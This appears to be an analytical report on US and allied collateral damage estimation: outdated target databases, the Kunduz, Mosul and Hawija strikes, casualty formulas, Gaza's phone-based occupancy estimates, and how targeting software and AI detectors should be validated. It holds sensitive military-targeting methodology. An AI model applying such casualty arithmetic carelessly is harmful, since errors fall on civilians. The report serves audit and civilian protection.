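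The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote that the 90-day and 180-day limits do not set a schedule for updating databases or the graphics used in estimates. A command can therefore meet the limits by using a photograph taken last week while relying on a much older description of what the building is for.

### Why a check can pass and still be wrong

If an army barracks on the target list became a primary school six years ago and nobody changed its function code, a search for school codes will not return it. The building will be missing from the no-strike list, so comparing the two lists will find no conflict. This can happen even when staff follow both rules correctly, because both lists rely on the same outdated record.

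Only evidence from outside that record can reveal the mistake. A recent image might show a playground, or observers might see children arriving each morning. The Level 1 search for unlisted objects may not help, because an analyst who accepts the target's recorded function may examine only the objects around it.

Software can make the same lookup much faster without making it more reliable. Suppose one target record in every 200 has the wrong function code. A staff that processes 10 targets a day will encounter such a record about once every 20 days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will encounter about five a day and have far less time to investigate each one. Tests of the software may not reveal the problem, because a tool that reproduces every outdated entry will get a perfect score if testers check its answers against MIDB.

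Faster software could instead free people to look for outdated records, or it could find some itself by comparing database entries with public maps. To do that reliably, the tool needs evidence independent of the database, and someone has to follow up when the two disagree.

### MIDB and its delayed replacement

Keeping MIDB current takes a lot of manual work. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* describes the database as "manually intensive" and more than 30 years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a 2026 article that summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, which helps explain why an analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab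 never reached it.

Manual upkeep also needs trained people, and a shortage of them affects the records before any AI tool uses them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He recalled struggling to fill targeting jobs as early as 2017.

DIA began developing a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), in 2018. It is meant to collect and combine far more kinds of data than MIDB, including signals and text. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that MIDB did not meet current needs and that DIA had not planned adequately for working with the organizations that would use MARS. According to GAO, DIA and those organizations had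 identified policy, technical and operational risks, including the variety of data that the system had to take in.

DIA had held workshops and town halls to gather requirements, but GAO concluded that its plan for testing and for involving users "lacks key details", as quoted in the trade publication Executive Gov. This matters because the military commands that use these records also report when a site has changed. If the new system makes reporting difficult, its contents will go out of date as the old system's did.

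MARS's completion date has slipped several times. Executive Gov (2023) reported that DIA expected the system to be fully operational in 2025. In 2024, Defense One reported a delay of about a year, and Defense Daily gave a target of early 2026. MIDB was to remain in service until then. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, The Decoder still described MIDB as the central database and the transition as years behind schedule.

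Even a finished MARS would not automatically correct the old records. Scott Berrier, then the director of DIA, said in 2023 that the new system "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds modern tools and sources, according to Executive Gov. Showing an old entry beside a new satellite image could help an analyst spot a contradiction, but a wrong function code will carry over from MIDB to MARS unless someone or something checks for contradictions. GAO's findings date from 2020, so they do not show how well DIA has handled the problem since.

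### The Kunduz hospital strike

An accurate no-strike record does not protect a site if the people firing cannot see that record. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). MSF had given US officials the correct coordinates. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the hospital was properly entered in the no-strike database, but the aircrew had no ready access to the database during the strike.

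The gunship was supporting US special forces and their Afghan partners. Its intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 meters from the hospital. The hospital roughly matched the description of that building, and the crew fired on it instead. No red cross or other recognized medical symbol was readily visible to the crew at night. Investigators also found poor communication and coordination, equipment failures and fatigue. They concluded that neither the aircrew nor the ground force knew the aircraft was firing on a hospital.

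The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began contacting US officials at about 2:19. Their messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realized what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38. CENTCOM judged that several US personnel took inadequate steps during this time. The investigation counted at least 30 deaths and 37 injuries. MSF puts the death toll at 42, including 14 of its own staff. The US military has not independently verified the higher figure.

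This misidentification shows that the timing of a no-strike check matters as well as the quality of the list. Checking the intended target would not have flagged the hospital, because the Taliban-controlled building was 400 meters away. Catching the error required checking the coordinates the crew was actually aiming at. A tool that clears a target during planning but does not check the final aimpoint against the list would miss the same error.

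The strike also came two months before the 2015 instruction took effect, so that edition did not apply to it. Under the later rules, a similar attack might still have no collateral damage estimate, because the exemption for aircraft guns covers even the largest gun on an AC-130U. The requirement to check the target against the latest no-strike list applies regardless of gun size.

CENTCOM (2016) lists the changes that General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, ordered after the strike. Staff verified the coordinates of MSF sites and similar facilities, and aircraft began carrying the no-strike data from takeoff so that crews would depend less on in-flight communications. An order reinforced the use of the no-strike list, and more than 9,000 personnel received extra training. MSF received direct contact details for the US command center. The military identified 16 service members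 whose conduct warranted possible administrative or disciplinary action, and its measures included reprimands and removal from command. Campbell found that some had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but did not call the failures a war crime because they were unintentional.

Loading the no-strike list before takeoff gives the crew access to it in flight, but if a command adds a hospital after the list is loaded, the crew will not see it without an update. The strike record should therefore show which version of the list the crew carried and whether anyone checked the final aimpoint against it.

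## Weapon effects and the area at risk

A no-strike list and a recent image show a staff where the homes, schools and clinics are. At each of Levels 1 to 4, the analyst checks whether these buildings are close enough to the target for a weapon's effects to reach them, each time assuming a more specific weapon or method of attack.

### One comparison, repeated

The collateral effects radius is the distance from the aimpoint or target edge within which a weapon's risk to civilians exceeds a set threshold, and it marks the edge of the hazard area on the map. The result is "low" if the nearest civilian object is at or beyond this radius, and "high" otherwise.

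Suppose the nearest house is 150 meters from a warehouse that planners want to destroy. The radii in this table are invented because the US military keeps the real ones on a classified network.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Invented radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The farthest-reaching conventional weapon | 1,000 m | High |
| 2 | The farthest-reaching precision-guided weapon | 400 m | High |
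| 3 | One chosen warhead, exploding on the surface | 250 m | High |
| 3 | The same warhead, exploding underground or inside the target | 170 m | High |
| 4 | As in the row above, but testing blast against the house's type of construction | 60 m | Low |

The house is in the same place in every row. The rows differ because the commander has accepted limits on the weapon and, at Level 4, the analyst also measures a different kind of harm.

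An open-air market at the same distance would not pass, because its visitors have no walls around them. Under the 2015 instruction, an outdoor civilian object inside the Level 3 hazard area requires a Level 5 casualty estimate, regardless of the Level 4 result.

The measured distance to nearby civilian objects also depends on the starting point. Before anyone has chosen aimpoints, the analyst measures from the outline of the whole target. Later the analyst can measure from each aimpoint, which often gives a longer distance. If a facility has several aimpoints, the highest level required for any of them generally applies to the whole facility.

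At Level 4 the radius depends on how well nearby buildings resist blast. The analyst can use the nearest building, the weakest one, or each in turn, and must tell the commander the assumptions behind the estimate. If nobody can tell how a building was constructed, the analyst uses an average value from the table. That average could be too small for a very weak building, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want analysts to look for the closest match before they record a building as "unknown".

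### What the thresholds allow

At Levels 1 to 3, a person beyond the radius should have less than a 10 percent chance of serious wounds. The reference person stands unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. The main danger is usually flying fragments.

The 10 percent threshold applies to each person, so the size of a crowd outside the radius does not affect the result. If 100 people stood just beyond the radius, the threshold alone would permit almost 10 serious injuries on average. The true figure should usually be lower, because the tables round up and the radius allows for the weapon missing its aimpoint.

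At Level 4 the threshold is less than 1 percent fractional structural damage, roughly the share of a nearby building that the blast damages. The threshold is based on structural damage because civilians are expected to be mostly indoors, where collapsing walls and debris are the main danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that nobody had characterized the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although combat experience had shown it to be a significant hazard.

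The instruction's overview refers to less than 1 percent damage, but its Level 4 appendix refers to a less than 1 percent probability of damage. These are different quantities, so a programmer would need to find out which one the tables use.

### How far the weapon may miss

A radius has to cover the weapon's effects and also the chance that it lands in the wrong place. Delivery error is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of weapons should land. Target location error is the equivalent distance for the coordinates: 90 percent of the time, the target's true position lies within it. The method combines them as follows:

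total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

A delivery error of 6 meters and a target location error of 8 meters combine to give a total error of √(36 + 64) = 10 meters. This is less than their sum of 14 meters because two independent errors rarely both reach full size in the same direction.

The total error depends mostly on the larger of the two errors. If a tool used poor imagery and located the target only to within 30 meters, the total would be 30.6 meters even with the accurate bomb. The published radii include an allowance for total error, which for guided bombs at Level 3 is based on the least accurate guidance system that fits the warhead. But if a tool's coordinates are less accurate than the tables allow for, the radius will be too small, so an auditor should ask how the tool derives them. The formula also doesn't account for misidentification, so the calculated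 error can be small even when the coordinates are for the wrong house.

Moving targets need an extra margin because the tables assume the location error of a fixed target, and distance must be measured at the moment of explosion. The analyst has to allow for the weapon's flight time and for the target's speed and turns. One permitted method is to draw the radius around the houses along the expected route and call the result "low" only if the vehicle will be outside those areas when the weapon explodes.

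### Five ways to reduce the harm

Planners have five ways to reduce the harm while still attacking the target. They can delay the fuze so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, where soil or walls absorb the fragments. They can set the bomb to explode in the air, which reduces the blast on nearby buildings. They can choose the direction of approach, because most fragments fly forward. They can account for shielding from walls, other buildings or thick vegetation. They can move the aimpoint so that the hazard area no longer touches the civilian object.

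These techniques have drawbacks. A buried bomb throws debris out of its crater, and an air burst is more dangerous to people outdoors. A shifted aimpoint may leave the target standing. Enemy defenses may stop an aircraft from approaching in the planned direction, and the 2015 instruction makes that direction only a recommendation for guided weapons. An estimate that relies on any of these techniques describes the planned attack, so an investigator needs to know whether the crew followed the plan.

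### What a "low" result leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's method for estimating collateral damage excludes weapon malfunctions, unpredictable passers-by, secondary explosions, unknown delivery errors, tactics that the operator changes on the spot, and the marking and adjusting rounds that artillery crews fire to correct their aim. In McNeal's figures, malfunctions were second only to failed identification as a cause of civilian harm in pre-planned CENTCOM operations.

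The instruction excludes secondary explosions because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. It asks commanders to "remain cognizant" of the added risk but gives no number for it. By contrast, if a strike could release a toxic cloud or a flood, for example from a chemical plant or a raised canal, specialist agencies model the release and the analyst adds their casualty figure to the estimate. The instruction lists fertilizer stores among its examples of toxic hazards, so an analyst could have a casualty figure for the poisonous cloud from a fertilizer store but none for the explosion.

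A "low" result at Levels 1 to 4 therefore means that the modeled risk outside the hazard area stays below the threshold, provided that the staff have identified the target correctly, the analyst has found every civilian object, the weapon works and nothing else explodes. Level 5, which estimates casualties within the areas that the radii define, relies on the same assumptions.

### Mosul, March 2017

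On 17 March 2017, US-led coalition aircraft bombed a house in the al-Jadida district of Mosul, Iraq, where two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi troops. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) sets out the findings of the military inquiry, for which Isler, a US Air Force brigadier general, was the investigating officer.

The officer who approved the strike chose a single 500-pound-class guided bomb with a delayed fuze and 192 pounds of explosive, and expected its effects to stay on the second floor. Later engineering analysis supported this, finding that the bomb alone should have damaged at most 16 to 20 percent of the structure. The summary does not report a CDE level.

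Instead, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had placed at the back of the second floor, and the house collapsed. Investigators conservatively estimated the charge of these explosives at more than four times the bomb's. The collapse and explosion killed 101 civilians sheltering on the floors below and four in the house next door. Witnesses and news media reported another 36 people whom the inquiry could not account for.

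The physical evidence for a second explosion is strong. The crater and the worst damage were at the rear of the house, away from where the bomb entered, and bomb-disposal specialists found residues of explosives that this type of bomb does not contain.

Isler concluded that the strike was lawful and that the approving officer could not have predicted that civilians would be there or how the hidden explosives would affect the blast. The conclusion about the explosives is more convincing than the one about the civilians. Coalition surveillance had seen fighters force families out of their homes in the district, so displaced people had to be sheltering somewhere. Iraqi soldiers had watched the house for three days without seeing civilians, but this was weak evidence that the lower floors were empty. Isler also reports that fighters had knocked holes in walls to move between buildings unseen.

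### Hawija, June 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s hit a car-bomb factory in the industrial zone of Hawija, Iraq. The staff who planned the strike knew that Islamic State made bombs there. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a Dutch government commission chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, reconstructed the collateral damage estimate from interviews and partly redacted records.

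US planners first calculated that five 500-pound-class bombs were the best way to destroy the factory. The commission infers that this plan was rated "5 High", while the coalition's limit was zero expected civilian casualties. The planners then switched to one 500-pound-class bomb and five 250-pound bombs that scatter fewer fragments. This lowered the rating to "5 Low", with one expected casualty by day (the site's guard) and none at night. Dutch officers moved the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight. The planners expected property damage because neighboring commercial buildings 12 to 15 meters away were well inside the hazard area.

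The Defensie Operatiecentrum (2016), the Dutch defense ministry's operations center, described enormous secondary explosions that made it impossible to observe the effect of the remaining bombs. According to The Intercept (2022), the factory held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosive material, over 20 times the combined weight of the six bombs, casings included. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge. The stockpile was about 200 times the charge of the Mosul bomb. If all of it exploded with the same force per kilogram as that charge, the same pressure would have reached roughly six times as far.

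At least 70 civilians died, according to an addendum from the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026). PAX, a Dutch peace organization, puts the figure at 85 or more. It worked with partners to interview 119 people directly affected by the strike. The commission wrote the addendum after video from the morning after the strike turned up at a Dutch air base in 2025. The defense ministry had previously told the commission that someone had recorded over the video. The footage shows destruction across the industrial zone and in parts of the adjoining neighborhoods.

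The commission's main finding is that the intelligence services missed the large quantity of explosives. It also found that US and Dutch personnel should have known that people lived in the industrial zone, where the population had grown as displaced families moved in. In its view, the responsible US commander knowingly took a risk by going ahead with limited intelligence and homes nearby. The Dutch had no intelligence specialist or lawyer at the coalition's air operations center. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further Reforms* (2025) adds that the Dutch had no way to verify the American information. The Dutch defense minister accepted all the commission's recommendations and apologized.

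The Intercept reports that CENTCOM's chief of targets insisted the strike, including the estimate, had followed the rules. That may well be true, because the staff worked from the 2012 edition of the instruction, which excluded secondary explosions in the same words as the 2015 edition. Switching to lighter bombs lowered the estimate but did not reduce the amount of explosives on the ground.

The method had no input for the size of the stockpile, so even exact intelligence about it would not have corrected the calculation. It could only have changed the commander's judgment. The commander already had some reason for caution, because US analysts had recorded the site as a car-bomb factory and weapons cache, and the CIA had warned of possible harm to the adjacent neighborhood. The 2012 edition told commanders to add their own experience to the figures, and the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet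 Hawija takes this to include considering secondary explosions.

### Where software enters

Analysts can work through the method by hand, but during the campaign against Islamic State a computer program did the calculation. Targeting staff entered details such as the weapon, the surroundings, the target's structure and the time of day. The joint technical group on munitions validates such tools and issues new tables of radii every year, so an auditor should check which year's tables a tool uses.

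A second kind of software estimates shielding. The technical group must accredit these tools, because ordinary line-of-sight software can misjudge how a weapon and its fuze behave. Errors matter because the casualty estimate excludes any building the analyst treats as shielded. The 2015 instruction also allows analysts to judge shielding by hand.

A "low" result at Level 3 or 4 holds only for the warhead analyzed or one with a smaller radius, so automated weapon pairing, which Maven offers, can invalidate an estimate. If the planned aircraft becomes unavailable and the software substitutes one with a larger bomb, the earlier result no longer applies. Testers can stage this situation and check whether the software blocks the substitute or prompts for a new estimate.

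Image-based detection could speed up the search for buildings inside the hazard area, but missing a building is a more serious error than marking one that isn't there. While a rock marked as a house leads only to unnecessary analysis, if the model misses the only house inside the radius, the result is "low" and the analysis ends.

If a detector misses 3 percent of houses and one house lies inside the hazard area, the chance of a false "low" is 3 percent. With two houses, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,100 if the misses are independent. A missed house is therefore most likely to cause a false "low" in thinly built areas and at the higher levels, where the hazard area has shrunk and one building may decide the result. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the detector may miss both houses if they are mud-brick and look like the ground around them.

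A model that detects only permanent buildings could miss some of the people at greatest risk. Under the 2015 rules, analysts may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building without a roof. They must count tents, which they usually treat as outdoor objects because cloth does not stop fragments.

### Validating a table and a learned model

Calculation tools and building detectors need different evidence. A calculation tool looks up a published radius, whereas a building detector is a model trained on labeled example images, and there is no published value for each new image it processes.

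| | Table of radii | Learned building detector |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare it with | Measured weapon effects, and the published table | Buildings that people have confirmed independently, in images kept out of training |
| What a test covers | The listed warheads, fuzes and conditions | The terrain, season, sensor and building types in the test |
| When to test again | When the table or the software changes | After retraining, and when the area or imagery changes |
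| Most dangerous error | A radius that is too small | A missed building inside the hazard area |

Validating a detector takes many examples. If it finds all 300 houses in a random test sample, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of similar houses. They would need a comparable sample for tents and another for a different region. The average miss rate over all buildings could be low even if the rate is high for the weakest ones, which have the largest radii at Level 4.

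The validation duty in the 2015 instruction does not cover software that proposes targets, and it does not clearly cover a detector that determines which buildings appear on the map. A command could therefore use an accredited calculator with an untested list of buildings. If the detector had missed a house, the calculator would work correctly and still return "low" for it.

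## Estimating the number of civilian casualties

At Level 5 of the collateral damage estimation procedure, the analyst calculates how many civilians the weapon would kill or injure. The lower levels assess only whether civilians are within its reach. Most targets reach Level 5 only after every lower level has given a "high" result, but some go there regardless of distance. These include dual-use facilities, targets where civilians are or may be acting as human shields against their will or without knowing it, and targets where an attack could cause a chemical, biological, radiological or environmental hazard that planners cannot prevent. A target that has had a Level 5 analysis stays classified at that level.

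The glossary of the 2015 instruction counts injured people as casualties, so the estimate covers injuries as well as deaths. Comparing it with a death toll alone will make the estimate look more cautious than it was.

### The formula

The analyst fills in one line of a worksheet for each building or outdoor area that the weapon's effects would reach, leaving out any that something else shields. Each line uses the same formula:

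casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

1. Multiply the building's length, width and number of floors to get its total floor area.
2. Estimate what share of the building lies inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5 percent, and multiply the floor area by that share.
3. Look up the population density, in people per 1,000 square feet, for that type of building by day, by night and during special events.
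4. Choose a casualty factor, the fraction of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties. It can only be 1.0 or 0.25.
5. Multiply, then add up the lines separately for day, night and special events. Add any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from toxic releases or floods, and round up to a whole number.

The factor for an indoor space is 0.25 if only the outer half of the collateral effects radius reaches the building, and 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half. It is also 1.0 for outdoor areas and dual-use targets.

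For example, half of a two-story school measuring 100 by 60 feet might lie inside the outer part of the hazard area. The school has 12,000 square feet of floor area, of which 6,000 are affected. The real density tables are not public, so this example assumes that a school holds 20 people per 1,000 square feet during the day. That makes 240 people in the building and 120 in the affected half, and multiplying 120 by a factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of 30 casualties. If the database still lists the building as a warehouse, with an assumed 1 person per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 1.5, which rounds up to 2.

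### Which inputs matter most

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10 percent error in any one of them changes the answer by 10 percent. Some inputs are likely to be more wrong than others. This table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the invented example.

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| The analyst puts the affected share at 55 percent instead of 50 | 33 |
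| The analyst measures each side 10 percent too long | 37 |
| The analyst counts three floors instead of two | 45 |
| Displaced families sleep in the school at night, at 40 people per 1,000 square feet | 60 |
| One corner of the school falls within the inner half of the radius | 120 |
| The database lists the school as a warehouse | 2 |

Errors in measuring the building have little effect on the casualty estimate, and an analyst can check most of them against an image. The casualty factor can change the estimate fourfold when the aimpoint moves by a meter, although the real danger to the people inside hardly changes. An auditor should therefore look closely at buildings near the halfway line.

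Of the inputs, population density can be wrong by the largest amount and is the hardest to see from above. In the table's nighttime case, an analyst who assumed that schools are empty after dark would have entered zero instead of 60. Planners made a similar mistake at Hawija, where they expected no casualties at night in an industrial zone that had filled with displaced families.

### Where the densities come from

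Each US regional command is responsible for the density tables for its own area, and can use more than one table for a country to reflect differences within it. Commands work with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, to set priorities for new tables. The blank form in the released instruction lists about 30 kinds of place, including four types of housing, schools, hospitals, restaurants, warehouses, stations and stadiums. It has separate columns for day, night and "episodic events", such as religious holidays.

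According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the table's figures reflect local habits and start from the standard maximum density for each activity. A restaurant's daytime figure should therefore be closer to the density of a full dining room than a nearly empty one. This makes the table unlikely to underestimate the number of people in a building used for its listed purpose, but it could do so if people use the building for something else.

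If a ground commander has a more refined estimate for a particular building, the analyst should use it instead of the table, but the result remains valid only as long as the force maintains positive identification and its pattern-of-life data. Under the instruction, staff should document the pattern of life behind an estimate of zero for a cemetery. Staff could sensibly do the same for any building that a tool reports as empty.

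Default population densities can be far too low for tents. When nobody can establish the pattern of life, analysts give tents the density of poor rural housing. If that density were 6 people per 1,000 square feet, a 200-square-foot tent would count as 1.2 people, although a displaced family of six might be living in it. For a camp of 100 such tents, the formula would start from 120 people, when the actual number would be 600 if each housed six people.

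### Why the result is not a count

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a Level 5 estimate must never "be portrayed as a precise 'casualty count'". They explain that there is no precise way to predict who will be present, and that the population densities used in the estimate are only as good as someone's knowledge of the region.

Another reason is that the estimate applies a density averaged over many buildings to a single one. The school in the example might be closed that day, or hosting a meeting for the whole town. The formula also leaves out the people in half of the school, but all 240 people inside would be at risk if the building collapsed, as the house in Mosul did.

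Commanders still need a number to compare with the casualty cutoff value. But if the screen shows only "2", they can't tell whether observers counted two people in the house or a table or an algorithm supplied the figure. A tool could display the source and time of the population figure beside the number, along with a plausible range.

### Estimating who is left from their phones

When a war displaces most of the population, tables of normal population density soon become inaccurate. Israel's military has dealt with this in Gaza by using mobile phone data to estimate how many people remain in each area.

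In October 2023, journalists at a command center in Beer Sheva saw the system's map, which divided Gaza into 620 blocks and colored each by how many residents had left. Human Rights Watch (2024), which analyzed this and three other Israeli military tools, notes that the system reportedly tracked more than a million phones, close to the number of active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before the war. Officers told the journalists that the information helped the military decide what it could do in each place and which types of weapons to use.

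In December 2024 a New York Times investigation reported how the military turned these area figures into casualty estimates. A Reuters account published by Nukta quotes the newspaper's finding that the military "often relied on a crude statistical model" based mainly on phone usage, instead of extensive surveillance of the building. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes the steps. The system compares phone and Wi-Fi use in a block with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remain. Intelligence officers then assume that the people in a particular building left at the same rate:

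estimated occupants = prewar residents × share of the block's population that remains

If half of the block's residents have left, a house that had ten residents before the war is counted as having five. This calculation is much simpler than most of what people call AI, but a more advanced model would serve the same purpose at this step. It also covers the target building itself, whereas most lines on the US worksheet concern neighboring buildings.

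+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) relies on two unnamed intelligence sources, who said the practice was continuing in May 2025. Areas where no more than 20 percent of the population supposedly remained appeared in green. A house there with ten prewar residents would count as two people. One source said the whole part of Khan Younis where their unit was operating was green, but it "clearly wasn't" empty. The magazine also reports that a strike on a school killed three times as many civilians as the military had estimated were there.

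In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what may be some of the underlying data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the code contained information about movements and attacks, and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The organization could not confirm what the data were for, or document when and where the military used the tools. According to a companion article (Human Rights Watch, 2024), the military had not answered the detailed questions the organization sent that May. If the starting figures did come from the old census, the estimates would have been too low wherever the population had grown, even with perfect phone data.

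### How a good average gives a bad estimate

Suppose a neighborhood had 1,000 residents, ten in each of 100 houses, and 200 of them remain. The method assigns two people to every house. The table shows possible situations for a house that the military is about to attack.

| What happened | Estimate | People in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Two people stayed in every house | 2 | 2 |
| Twenty whole families stayed, including this one | 2 | 10 |
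| Two people stayed in every house, but half of the remaining phones are dead | 1 | 2 |
| Two people stayed, and a displaced family of eight without working phones joined them | 2 | 10 |
| Two people were there at the time of the estimate, and six more came back to sleep | 2 | 8 |

In the second row, the phone data are perfect and the neighborhood total is exactly right, but the estimate is wrong for all 100 houses because 80 are empty and 20 hold ten people each. These errors would balance out over many strikes if the military picked houses at random, but a house where a suspect is at home is always occupied. Fortune (2024), summarizing earlier reporting by +972 Magazine, writes that the Israeli military tended to bomb suspects at home and used automated systems to tell when they had arrived. For such strikes, the neighborhood average is too low. The magazine's sources also said that some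 systems often misjudged how many other people were in the building.

The system also cannot distinguish a phone without power from one whose owner has left. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, Gaza's only power station stopped working, and the fighting badly damaged the phone network. If several relatives shared the last charged phone, the system would count them as one person. Comparing current phone use with prewar use corrects for people who never had a phone only if they left at the same rate as everyone else. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that elderly people, people with disabilities and orphans remain even in areas that Israeli forces have occupied for some time, because nobody can help them leave. Many of them are also unlikely to carry a phone.

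Cell towers also give only an approximate position, so a phone near the edge of a block may register in the wrong block. That error can raise an estimate as easily as lower it. A person with two phones can also raise it, but most of the other errors lower it.

Finally, an estimate can go out of date as people move. In Gaza, a new evacuation order could empty one block and fill another within hours, so a figure from the morning might be wrong by night. An investigator would need to know when the phone data was collected as well as when the estimate was made.

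### The Israeli military's response

In a January 2025 response to the New York Times, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) called the published account of its use of neighborhood evacuation rates "partial and flawed" and described its reliance on them as "occasional". It said its methods of assessing civilian harm had achieved high accuracy rates, but gave no figure. It also said it added precautions such as visual surveillance and careful timing whenever feasible. The IDF acknowledged that some ways of assessing casualties were unfeasible in certain phases of the war, but argued that this broke no law because a commander has to judge by the information reasonably available at the time.

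In an earlier statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that its procedures require staff to assess the expected collateral damage individually for each target, using a variety of methods and intelligence. This statement is compatible with the press reports if the assessment for some houses consisted of multiplying the number of prewar residents by the block's rate. The remaining disagreement is over how often staff did this and what else they checked.

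Just Security argues that closer checks were feasible because Gaza is only about 25 miles long, drones cover it around the clock, and the military can observe any building there within minutes. This argument is strong for planned strikes but weaker for the first weeks of the war, because a military that can watch any one house may not be able to watch thousands at once. Drones also cannot see who is asleep indoors. However, the sources in +972 Magazine described the same method in use 19 months into the war, when the emergency of the first weeks was a much weaker reason for not checking more closely.

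The claim of high accuracy is hard to assess. Just Security cites media reports that American officers and people inside the Israeli military repeatedly warned senior officials that the method was inaccurate, and that reviews of strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed. Without those counts, nobody could calculate an accuracy rate for the strikes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, says there is no reason to doubt the accuracy of the military's estimates because Israeli intelligence is sophisticated. But the commentary appeared in mid-2024, before the New York Times described the method, and it offers no test results. Good intelligence about Gaza also does not improve the estimate for a particular house if nobody uses it for that house.

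### Whether better sensing could beat the tables

The fixed tables also apply an average to one building, so they don't reflect changes such as a school becoming a shelter or people moving into an industrial zone. Phones switched on in a school at 2 a.m., or laundry or cooking fires in recent images, could reveal such changes. Using these signs would raise estimates that the tables put too low.

The Gaza method, as described in the reports, mostly starts from full occupancy and adjusts the estimate downward. Raising and lowering an estimate may both be justified, but they need different standards of proof, because a mistaken reduction can get people killed, while a mistaken increase leads to extra analysis or a delayed strike. The 2015 instruction allows analysts to replace the table when they have a more refined estimate for a specific building, but an evacuation rate for several city blocks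 arguably does not qualify.

An article in Just Security supports the use of statistics with an example from the Second World War. Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was producing 246 a month. Spies had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. A small sample can therefore give a better estimate of a total than traditional intelligence. But a strike planner needs to know what is in a particular building, and an estimate of Germany's total tank production would not show whether a tank was there.

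RUSI suggests that a planning model could let staff compare the civilian impact of different weapons and locations faster than people could alone, which might reduce deaths or lead a commander to cancel a strike. It adds that without the results of past strikes, the model will repeat its errors and may get worse as conditions change.

A fair test would compare a sensing tool with the density table on the same buildings. Testers would record both estimates first and then count the occupants independently, such as through prolonged observation or later interviews with residents. They would not need to wait for strikes, since they could also count the occupants of buildings that are never attacked, which make up most of the buildings in a war zone. The sample should include shelters, counts made at night and during power cuts, and plenty of buildings that the tool reports as empty or nearly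 empty.

The test's usefulness would depend on how testers measured error. In the neighborhood where 20 whole families stayed, the average error is zero, so that figure alone would make the method look perfect. Testers should also report how often the true number was far above the estimate, with a separate figure for occupied buildings, where the method was wrong by a factor of five every time. If a tool made fewer large underestimates than the table in those buildings, that would be good evidence that it protects civilians. The Israeli military's published replies contain no such comparison.

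## Casualty thresholds, approval and the proportionality judgment

After the analyst estimates casualties, someone has to decide whether the strike can go ahead and who has the authority to approve it. Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst compares the estimate with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV). The result is "5 low" if the estimate is at or below the cutoff and "5 high" if it is above.

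### How the cutoff works in the 2015 instruction

Only one of the estimates for day, night and special events has to meet the cutoff. The analyst then restricts the attack to the times whose estimates meet it. The cutoff of 5 in this table is invented.

| Day | Night | Special event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 low, at any time |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 5 low, night attack only |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 5 low, but not during the event |
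| 30 | 12 | 2 | 5 low, only during the event |
| 30 | 12 | 40 | 5 high |

The Hawija strike fits this pattern, since its estimate met the coalition's limit of zero only at night.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) require the defense secretary or the president to approve a "5 high" strike, unless an order has delegated that authority. Such strikes go through a national review of sensitive targets. A target can also be sensitive for other reasons, such as the risk that the weapon's effects could cross a border. The defense secretary or president normally sets the casualty cutoff for each operation. If neither does, the regional commander may set one.

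The cutoff applies to each target separately. If the cutoff is 5 and a force carries out 100 strikes a day, each with an estimate of 4 civilian casualties, the force should expect 400 civilian casualties a day, yet none of the strikes needs higher approval. If software lets a force attack more targets, it also increases the total harm the force can cause without senior review.

Planners are supposed to look for a weapon or strike time that lowers the casualty estimate, but an automated tool that tries many combinations may find one that passes only because its estimate is wrong. Suppose the threshold is 5 casualties, and 20 possible plans would each cause 8 but each have a 10 percent chance of being estimated at 5 or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 88 percent. The real chance would probably be lower because plans for the same target share population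 figures. An auditor should still ask to see the rejected plans as well as the chosen one.

### Where the cutoff came from

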